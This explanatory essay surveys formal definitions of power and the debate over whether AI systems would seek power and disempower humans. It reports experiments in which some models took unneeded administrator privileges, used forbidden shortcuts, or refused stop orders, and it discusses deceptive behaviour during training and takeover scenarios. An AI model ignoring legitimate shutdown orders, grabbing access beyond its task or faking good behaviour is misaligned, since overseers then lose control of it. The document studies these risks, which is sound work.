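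An agent that dislikes a single outcome gives it a utility of 0 and the rest 1. If it can remove the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it can only boost a good one, the bad outcome still has a 1/6 chance, so its expected utility is 5/6. An agent that likes a single outcome gives it a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it removes one of the others and 1/2 if it boosts its favourite.

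| Agent | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes a single outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes a single outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose nearly all agents dislike one outcome, which varies at random from agent to agent. This population meets Tarsney's conditions as long as a few agents have other utilities, and almost every agent in it will choose to remove an outcome. If nearly all agents instead like only one outcome, almost every agent will choose to boost. A complete ranking must rank removing first, rank boosting first or rank them equally, and in each case its prediction will be wrong for at least one of these populations.

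Tarsney considers a more ingenious measure, but it doesn't help. It takes the highest probability the agent could give to each possible set of outcomes, then averages these probabilities over all the sets. In the four-outcome case, both positions score 31/48. If the utilities are independent and uniform, as the rewards were in the POWER example, an agent's average expected utility is also the same in both positions, at 0.6. Yet hardly any agent would be indifferent between them. An agent does better with the power to remove an outcome if its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst together, and better with the power to boost one if they are worth less. With uniform utilities, half of all agents would prefer each position.

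We could break the tie if we knew something about how the agents got their goals. Tarsney describes agents as "easy to please" if they find most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if they find most nearly as bad as possible. Easy-to-please agents want protection from a few disasters, while hard-to-please agents want the means to bring about a few rare successes. For example, one tenant might accept anything short of eviction, while another will accept nothing but a new kitchen. They want different kinds of power, and there may be no fact about which kind is greater.

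### Near-absolute power

The disagreement disappears if an agent has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can rule out its worst outcome and make its best more likely at the same time. Its set contains every possible lottery, so no other position would give it more options. Both agents in the table would get an expected utility of 1.

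Absolute power is an idealisation, but small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. An agent that could give any outcome a 99% chance would get at least 99% of the expected utility that absolute power would bring. For the agent that likes a single outcome, this is far better than 1/3 or 1/2. But the agent that dislikes a single outcome can already get an expected utility of 1 by removing it. If the remaining 1% might bring that outcome about, the agent would rather keep what it has. Tarsney therefore makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, or who would lose a lot by seeking it.

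The convergence results are therefore most informative if a future AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks they may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of coming close to such power.

### What the definitions leave out

These definitions all treat other people's behaviour as part of the environment, like the weather. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings, even though nobody is overcoming resistance, which was central to Weber's idea of power. If two of them insist on different toppings, at least one loses this power. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents share an environment, one agent's empowerment sometimes rises only when another's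 falls, while in other cases they all do well.

A bare count of options also leaves out what the agent gives up to get them. A tenant who pays for a lawyer can do many new things but can no longer keep the money, so the new set of lotteries doesn't include the old one. POWER can account for such losses if we build them into the states and rewards. For example, someone might have to choose between two positions for an agent whose goal is still unknown, one with a single permanent option and the other with three. Choosing the second would raise POWER from 0.5 to 0.75, which would be worth a risk of up to one in three of ending up with nothing.

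The standard formula for POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that one possible policy is to pick the winning lottery numbers, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. The attack on HAWK-256 is a more realistic example. Before Mythos found it, anyone with a suitable computer could in principle have carried it out, so under the formula they all had the ability to break the scheme, even though nobody could in practice.

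To deal with this, Turner and colleagues replace the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, one door leads to two rooms that are easy to find. The other leads to one easy room and two hidden rooms, each of which the agent can enter only by choosing one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the second door has more POWER by the standard formula, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that doesn't know the two special actions gets only 1/2 from the second door and should take the first. As the agent learns how to reach more rooms, its power rises even though its surroundings stay the same, which is one precise sense in which greater capability brings greater power.

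*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner 2022) extends the earlier theorems about seeking power to many decision procedures that fall short of optimal. Empowerment builds in limited foresight by covering only the next *n* steps, so it can leave out something important just beyond them. If the box in Salge and colleagues' grid is six steps away, it has no effect on five-step empowerment. Making *n* very large doesn't solve the problem, because with 100 steps the agent can reach every square in the maze from every other, so all positions score the same.

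Finally, POWER depends on what we choose to count as a separate outcome. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes an environment in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem on options implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. By the earlier formula, one shutdown state gives a POWER of 0.5, but nine sheep-counting states give 0.9. If the agent doesn't care which sheep it counts, all nine states have the same reward and POWER falls back to 0.5.

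Empowerment has the same problem. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different result from turning it with the right. The results differ only if we count what the reader feels as well as which page is showing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this with an explicit "sensor", a setting that selects which parts of the future count. Settlements of £1,000 and £1,001 could likewise be one outcome or two. If we count every sum up to £10,000 separately, an agent that can only haggle over money will seem to have far more options than one that can keep a tenant in the flat.

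## Whether AI systems would seek power

Suppose a company gives the legal model a bank account and tells it to keep as many tenants as possible in their homes. More money would help, because the model could pay off arrears, hire barristers or buy the buildings. But it doesn't follow that the model would try to get more money, let alone take over the banks. Anyone who argues that AI will disempower humanity because power is useful has to explain why an AI would seek that much power.

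### Three claims about power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. It infers from the usefulness of certain means that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad separates the premise of this inference from its conclusion, then adds a stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
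- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. Thorstad, for example, could use money for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank, even if it were possible to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly criticizes stories in which an AI has one overriding goal, since humans and other evolved agents don't have one.

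Even a single-minded agent may have no reason to pursue something useful. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources so easily that the drawbacks would hardly ever deter it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know the drawbacks without knowing its desires. That seems too quick, because skill does reduce some drawbacks. Almost any agent with something else to do would rather earn a million pounds in a minute than in ten years. But if getting the money involves theft, skill doesn't reduce the drawback for an agent that objects to theft itself.

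Whether an AI would seek power also depends on the kind of power. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) compares two people on their way to an airport, only one of whom could afford a taxi if the bus broke down. That person has more power in the sense of being able to recover from setbacks, and an agent with a distant goal would nearly always want this ability. Control over resources that humanity needs is a different kind of power, and Levinstein and Rushing are much less sure that an AI would want it. Similarly, most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

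### An agent with random desires

Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. To test this, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants the debatable assumptions that Sia has desires and that they are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could go gets a random value, independent of the others, and Sia chooses the option with the highest expected value.

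In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are, even if one gets Sia all the world's oil and the other a sandwich. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities for three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia has two more biases when it makes a series of choices. One is toward having more choices later. Suppose Sia can take a different prize on each of ten days, but taking one ends the game. If the ten values come from the same distribution, Sia takes the first prize only when it is the best of the ten, which happens 10% of the time. The other bias is toward keeping its current desires. Suppose changed desires would make Sia choose *a* over *b*, while unchanged desires would leave both options open. Sia then has two possible futures if it keeps its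 desires and one if it changes them. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, but survival is a clear case of instrumental convergence in Tarsney's framework. The two accounts differ over whether an agent that survives and does nothing gets the same outcome as one that dies. Gallow's possible worlds include a record of what the agent, Sia, did, so "Sia is dead" and "Sia is alive but idle" are different worlds with unrelated values. Gallow defends this by arguing that a model shouldn't rule out an agent that wants to calculate digits of π and minds being interrupted.

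But unrelated values lead to some strange behaviour. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. All else equal, Sia will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow uses this to show that wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. The example works only because the model assigns unrelated values to stopping after one round and stopping after two. An agent that cared about anything outside the game would see these outcomes as nearly identical and take the safe option. Gallow's negative result about survival therefore depends on how we divide up outcomes, as the results about POWER do.

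Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. This is a good objection to the phrase "default outcome". It is less reassuring about the risk because, as Tarsney points out, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. If Sia had only two options, to seize power or not, the odds would be even in Gallow's own model. Real agents have many more options, but to be confident that an AI wouldn't seize power, we would need a reason to think that its desires are not random.

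### Three objections to the theorem about options

Turner and colleagues inferred from their theorem about options that most agents would avoid being shut down, and conjectured that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad has three objections to using this work as an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

The theorem supports a claim about shutdown, but an agent could resist shutdown just to go on saving whales, without wanting to disempower anyone. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but we would still need a reason to think it would try. Turner and colleagues offer the conjecture about resources as that reason, but they don't prove it. An agent might want to control the people who could switch it off, but disempowering them could also close off options, since there would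 be fewer independent agents to deal with. The theorem also doesn't establish how much an agent would sacrifice to keep its options open.

Thorstad's next objection uses Dreamland, the harmless sheep-counting network that replaces the single shutdown state. If real agents would enter Dreamland, as the theorem suggests, their designers have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then we can't infer what agents want from the number of states. In that case, an argument that agents would avoid shutdown has to rely on what they care about, not just on shutdown being a single state.

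The objection about rearranged rewards seems the strongest. Thorstad imagines an agent that can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has an entrance and two further states. The starting point and the entrances have a reward of 0, and the first row of the table gives the rewards for the remaining states. Each later row swaps the reward for shutdown with one other reward.

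| Rewards | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Shut down |
| Swapped with the right room | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | Go right |
| Swapped with the left room | 2 | 3 and 2 | 1 and 1 | Go left |

If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in about 19% of the possible rearrangements of the rewards. But the agent has the rewards in the first row, so it will shut down. The other 81% matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

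Thorstad compares this to someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements of the values that favour crime, but it wouldn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. If training shapes an AI's goals as a decent upbringing shapes a person's, we can't treat every rearrangement as equally likely.

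### Goals that survive training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to include training in the theory. They consider every goal that would have led to the behaviour the agent learned in training. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would both have led to the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

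Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If its goal favours shutdown, we can create a new goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training equally well, because neither state appeared in training. But a patient agent would now carry on, since it can collect the high reward repeatedly. If there are *n* suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is half if there is one such state and 90% if there are nine.

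The proof builds on *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which showed that such results require only that changing an agent's goal can redirect what it does.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because it counts only goals compatible with training. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from this set, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Training then gives no information about the rewards the agent will find there. They also assume that no reward is negative and that shutdown gives a reward only once, which makes shutdown less attractive from the start. And *n* depends on how we count states, so Dreamland is a problem here too. The result is best read as a conditional claim that an agent will probably avoid shutdown if training teaches it nothing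 about a new kind of situation and its goals there are random. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

Carlsmith's argument is less formal and doesn't assume that goals are random. If faulty objectives lead an AI to do something unintended, power will generally help it do more of the same, so other things being equal, it has an incentive to gain power. There are many small examples of faulty objectives. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the red brick's height and learned to turn that brick on its side instead. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in other environments.

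*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how such goals could survive training in a more capable system. A system that understood its situation would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, and training would strengthen the faulty goals that led it to seek them. Once it noticed training was over, it would pursue power more directly. This is a serious reply to the comparison with a decent upbringing because it gives a reason why good behaviour in training might be poor evidence of good goals.

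Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be misaligned to some degree, but thinks the argument needs a far greater degree. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but to disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about that outcome or value something else enough to outweigh it. The known examples come mostly from very simple systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because it was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

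That exchange is good evidence that language models understand what such an instruction means, which earlier writers couldn't assume. It is poor evidence about their motives, because a system hiding its goals would give the same answer. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and argues that anyone who expects a superintelligent agent to lack either must give a reason. Thorstad also objects that many arguments make AI a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

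People who expect AI to seek catastrophic power therefore have to show that training is likely to give systems goals that outweigh the loss of human power, not just imperfect goals. Neither the theorems nor the Lego brick example shows this. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth", but says the paper gives no argument that alignment will be difficult or that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

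What sceptics need to show depends on what they claim. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail, which requires no rival theory. Anyone who claims that the danger is small has to show that the motives AI systems acquire in training would persist when the systems had a real opportunity to take power. Training might, for example, give them an aversion to power. But if we know nothing about their basic preferences, Tarsney sees no reason to think an aversion to power is more likely than an attraction to it.

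### SysAdmin

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a sandboxed Linux computer. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. It looked for five kinds: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment, and concealment. For example, a model told to create a read-only account might do so but also give itself full control of the machine.

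The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which are no longer their developers' strongest. Each model attempted the same ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 attempts in total. The baseline instructions applied no special pressure. The other three conditions added a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, or both.

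Gemini 2.5 Pro also acted as the judge and flagged 51 attempts, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. After this correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of termination didn't raise the overall rate, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% at baseline before correction. But Opus 4.6 did react to the threat, often going back to repair earlier tasks and writing openly that it wanted to get above 70%.

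Judging by its rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for about 22 of the 40 confirmed cases. Azarm and colleagues think many of its flagged actions were hallucinations. The model had access to the names of upcoming tasks and would start on the next one before it had instructions, guessing what the task was. This went beyond what it was supposed to do, but it looks more like an error than an attempt to gain power.

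The true rates could also be higher than reported. Azarm and colleagues told the judge not to flag unneeded administrator privileges where using them is standard practice. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 attempts the judge hadn't flagged and assumed the rest were harmless.

Taking unneeded privileges only partly matches the theorems' definition of gaining power. A model with administrator access can put the machine into more states, so its POWER will usually rise, even if human administrators do the same thing every day. By that standard, the judge ignored some gains in power. But POWER doesn't depend on what a task requires, so it rises just as much when a model takes privileges it needs, which Azarm and colleagues count as safe. They also count as unsafe some actions that add no options, such as starting the next task early. And a model might take extra privileges without any plan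 to use them later, because it learned from text in which administrators often take them.

Another part of the experiment comes closer to the theorems about shutdown. Azarm and colleagues sent the models a security alert telling them to abandon their work, with a code that matched one in their original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both questioned whether the alert was genuine. Opus 4.6, at least, had some reason to, because the researchers couldn't send it a system message mid-conversation and had to send the alert as an ordinary user. A model that stopped work for anyone who had found the code would be easy to sabotage. The refusals therefore aren't good evidence that the models wanted to keep running. They are still a safety problem, because the models ignored a legitimate order to stop from the people in charge.

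### Does usefulness change what models do?

To test whether a model takes a shortcut because it is useful, researchers can make the shortcut useless and see whether the model still takes it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) did this in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget without approval. They varied the conditions, for instance by permitting the shortcut or blocking the official procedure.

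The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure was blocked, this rose to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and about 0.5% if it wasn't.

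This is evidence for something like Goal Pursuit on a small scale, since usefulness clearly affected what the models did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that it doesn't confirm the convergence thesis, which is about agents with many different final goals. The behavior also falls far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In one run, a model took 500 credits from another team because its own team was 500 short. It took what the job needed, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires an agent that would keep going despite almost any harm to others.

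Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Later analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. Other work in 2026 found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, but small additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently changed the rates substantially. A low rate under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low under another.

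Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. Their tasks were short, as were those in SysAdmin, which allowed at most 25 turns each. Neither experiment gave any model a chance at the near-absolute power that, according to Tarsney, would tempt most agents. A model that left another team's budget alone may have done so out of honesty or because it had too little to gain by taking it.

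## When power for AI means less power for people

Suppose an AI does seek power and gets a great deal of it. It may seem obvious that people would then have less, but Bales points out that a simple argument for this is invalid:

1. Whenever one party gains power over another, the other loses power.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore, people will lose power.

The opening premise is about power-over. When a landlord gains the ability to make a tenant obey, the tenant loses power. But when people predict that AI will gain power, they usually mean power-to, which an agent can gain by acquiring things like money and computing power, without ruling anyone. Bales gives the example of a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. The researcher gets rich and can do many new things, but so can the patients who recover. Someone who wanted to repair the argument would have to show either that AI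 will gain power over people, or that its power-to will reduce theirs.

### The coach and the kind landlord

Bales takes the idea of power-over from the political scientist Robert Dahl, and power-to from Pitkin and Peter Morriss. But power over someone doesn't always disempower them. The philosopher Amy Allen describes an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore counts power over someone as disempowerment only if it is illegitimate, and calls such illegitimate power domination.

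On Philip Pettit's view of freedom, one party can dominate another without using its power. A landlord who could evict a tenant at any time for no reason dominates the tenant, even if the landlord is too kind to do it. Bales thinks that if AI systems controlled the armies and the economy, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense even if they never gave an order. Bales concentrates on whether they would actively use that power, because that is harder to establish.

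Lukes and Lazar both count shaping what people believe and want as a way of exercising power. An AI that did this well could steer a society even if its members still voted and felt free.

### When power becomes rivalrous

The friends in Tarsney's pizza example can all have absolute power over the toppings at once because each would defer to the others. Tarsney thinks that when people want different things and won't defer, more power for one person means at least somewhat less for others, so anyone who seeks power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others.

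An AI could therefore be very powerful without reducing its users' power, as long as it deferred to them whenever they disagreed with it. It would probably increase their power, since they could get it to do things they couldn't do themselves.

But the pizza example counts what each friend can get given how the others will behave. A stricter test is what someone can get whatever the others do. None of the friends has absolute power by that test, because the others might start objecting. No two of them could have it together either, because if one could guarantee mushrooms, nobody else could guarantee a pizza without them. So the argument that Bales rejects does work for one extreme kind of power-to, because if an AI could bring about any outcome whatever people did, people couldn't guarantee anything.

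Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses the stricter test to define a person's power relative to an AI that only gives advice. The person's power is the value they can still secure by their own choices, whatever the AI tells them. Suppose a tenant makes good decisions alone, but in 80% of cases now follows the legal model's advice without checking it. If the advice is good, every decision turns out well. But the tenant can guarantee a good result in only 20% of cases, because the model could start giving bad advice. Oberman links this definition to Pettit's idea that what matters is what the other party could do, even if it never does it.

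People who rely on a deferential AI thus have a lot of power by the pizza test but may have very little by Oberman's. Which test matters more depends on how confident they can be that the AI will keep deferring.

### Three ways for people to lose power

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. For example, an AI might control a town's food supply and make the residents work by threatening to cut it off.
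- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships. An AI could cause this without giving anyone orders, for instance by taking so much farmland that the town couldn't feed itself.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

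People could suffer one of these without the others. The humans in the Milky Way example might live very comfortably, and the town without farmland might have no master. If a human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, since a human would still make the decisions.

### Useful and threatening

An AI might want power over people because their work is useful to it, or because they could shut it down or build a rival. Bales notes that both reasons apply only if the AI is in a "Goldilocks zone", with capabilities neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system couldn't control people, while one far better than people at everything would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them.

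If AI improves fairly steadily, some systems should pass through a stage where they can control people but still need them. But perhaps there is no such stage, because any system able to control people would also be able to do without them. A system might also dominate people during this stage, then leave them alone once they no longer mattered to its goals.

The zone may be wider than this single scale of capability suggests, because AI's abilities are uneven. Bales allows that a system could be strong in the ways that let it seize power and weak in others. For instance, an AI that was very good at hacking but had no robots would still need people to repair its data centre's cooling system.

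Even an AI that needed people might not use force against them. Countries sometimes go to war to get what others produce, but trade is often cheaper and less risky. If an AI attacked people, they would probably retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several AIs were competing for power, people might also ally with some against the others. An AI that hired people could get their labour without those risks, and the wages might make it easier for them to live as they liked.

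An AI that hired people might still dominate them, depending on what counts as domination. Allen discusses one view on which power over someone is domination unless it is exercised for their benefit, and another on which it isn't domination as long as they do benefit. An AI that paid good wages purely to achieve its own goals would dominate its workers on the first view, but perhaps not on the second. Trade can also be a means of control. Bales mentions critics who say that powerful countries have used trade and lending institutions to wield power over others.

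Trade protects people only while they have something to offer, and the threat of retaliation only while they can do damage. Both protections would weaken as AI improved. They would be strongest inside the Goldilocks zone, where AI would also have the most reason to dominate people. Bales leaves open whether capabilities there would favour trade or force. Above the zone, an AI would have little reason to dominate people, but also little reason to spare them if they were in the way.

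### Broad goals and scarce resources

An AI that neither needed nor feared people could still disempower them by taking what they need. It could also gain resources without leaving people with less, just as someone who invents a better way to mine copper may leave everybody with more of it. But stealing a resource is sometimes easier than producing it, and the supply that is easy to get may be limited. If an AI bought most of the electricity in a region where nobody could build new power stations quickly, households would have less.

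Using power can also leave people worse off. Bales cites the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that a person who plants trees or poisons a forest changes the conditions of life for other people, including later generations.

How much people would lose depends largely on how demanding the AI's goal is. Bales contrasts two stock-trading systems. One has to advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade, which is a narrow goal that would need few resources. The other has to make money, with no limit on how much, when or by what means. If it pursued this broad goal as hard as it could, it might take practically everything, and might repress people to prevent even slight interference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known version of this worry is that an AI might neither hate nor love you but have another use for your atoms. Bales replies that nobody has established that AI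 systems will have such extreme goals.

Narrow goals for AI would make disempowerment less likely, but they don't rule it out. Many systems could each take a little and together leave people without enough. And if a group of AIs could seize control of civilisation very easily, doing so might be the simplest way for each to achieve even a modest goal.

People might also misjudge which resources they would be competing with AI for. Oil and farmland are obvious candidates, but *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that an AI whose model of the world differed from ours might not seek any familiar kind of power. It might discover kinds that nobody has thought of, which people would find hard to guard.

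In the Milky Way example, an AI has broad goals but leaves the Earth alone. Bales suggests it might do so because it cares slightly about people, or because humanity has weapons that could survive an attack and strike back. People would keep everything they have now but have no part in nearly everything that happened afterwards. Whether that counts as disempowerment depends partly on whether it is bad, and Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

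### How much power would AI need?

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting these is speculative. The paper ends with ten claims that bear on the question. Four are about goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of these will have broad goals, people won't control the goals well enough, and the goals will give the systems reason to seek power. Three are about the ability to get power: AI systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks, they will outnumber people, and people will hand them a lot of power. The other three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than trade, and that AI will seek power in situations where its gain is people's loss.

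It would be a mistake to estimate the chance of radical disempowerment by multiplying the probabilities of the ten claims. Bales says it could happen even if some of the claims were false, and might not happen even if all were true. For example, the claims about the Goldilocks zone and force matter for domination, but an AI could incapacitate everyone by taking all the farmland even if both claims were false.

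That AI would need enormous power, though, because it would have to beat every government, company and rival AI in a struggle for things they couldn't survive without. Bales's conclusion seems right for this case. Models have improved so much since Bales wrote in 2024 that the claim about capability is now less speculative. Their progress on tests is much weaker evidence about whether they will have broad goals, or whether force would serve them better than trade.

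The conclusion also applies only to takeovers, in which AI seizes power. Bales mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI could make the world too complex for people to understand or shape.

### Giving power away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose power without any AI seizing it. People have some direct control over institutions through their votes and purchases. But institutions also serve people because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will lose that reason to serve people.

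Firms would replace their workers with AI and then let it make more of their decisions. AI would also produce more and more of the culture that shapes what people want. Governments that no longer depended on their citizens' work would have less reason to listen to them. As David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Each change could make the others harder to resist, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy.

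The result would be disenfranchisement, possibly followed by incapacitation. It would not require broad goals or force, so much of Bales's scepticism does not apply to it. It would still require AI that can do most jobs better than people, and even the best models of late 2026 cannot do that.

Researchers can study a small version of this in individuals. Oberman describes a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver wants to go to the same places as before but can guarantee reaching fewer of them.

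*Who's in Charge?* would not necessarily count this as disempowerment. It gives the similar example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. It says an AI assistant disempowers people if it leads them to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. It treats losing a skill or deferring to someone as harmless unless it has one of these effects. By this standard, the driver has lost nothing that matters as long as the directions stay good, but Oberman's definition also covers what would happen if the directions stopped being good.

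*Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe risk, that of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might only mean that different people were sending feedback. Users also rated conversations with these risks more favorably than average. That supports part of the gradual account, since a company that trained its models to please users might make them more reliant on AI without intending to. But the study can't show whether institutions are becoming less responsive to people.

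### Were people ever in control?

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) asks when humans were ever in control. David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), similarly objects that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, but writers define that control poorly. This is a good objection to the idea that humanity steers civilisation, since nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that idea. Workers who have never run a company still have some power over it because they can strike, and they would lose that power if the company no longer needed them.

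Marginal Revolution also sees no reason to expect AIs to collude against people, and doubts that American and Chinese systems would collude with each other. That is a useful reply to some takeover scenarios, but the gradual account doesn't require collusion. A firm might replace its staff with AI simply because its competitors had.

Tom Davidson's objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to answer. People who earned no wages could still own capital, and if AIs owned nothing, all income would go to humans. If AIs did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Humans would then have most of the money, so they would still decide what the economy and culture produced. Davidson also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose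 control if they had truthful AI advisers. He thinks the most convincing scenarios of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those outcomes.

However, people can own wealth without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. People whose AI systems made all their investments might likewise be owners in name only. People could also get richer while losing influence. If the economy grew to 100 times its present size and the share controlled by humans fell from 100% to 5%, humans would have five times as much as they do now, but AI would direct the other 95%.

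Davidson doubts that handing decisions to an aligned AI would be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a better decision-maker might give them more of what they want. People would keep their power under the pizza test as long as the AI deferred to them, but under Oberman's test they would have given it up, however well things turned out.

### Could people respond in time?

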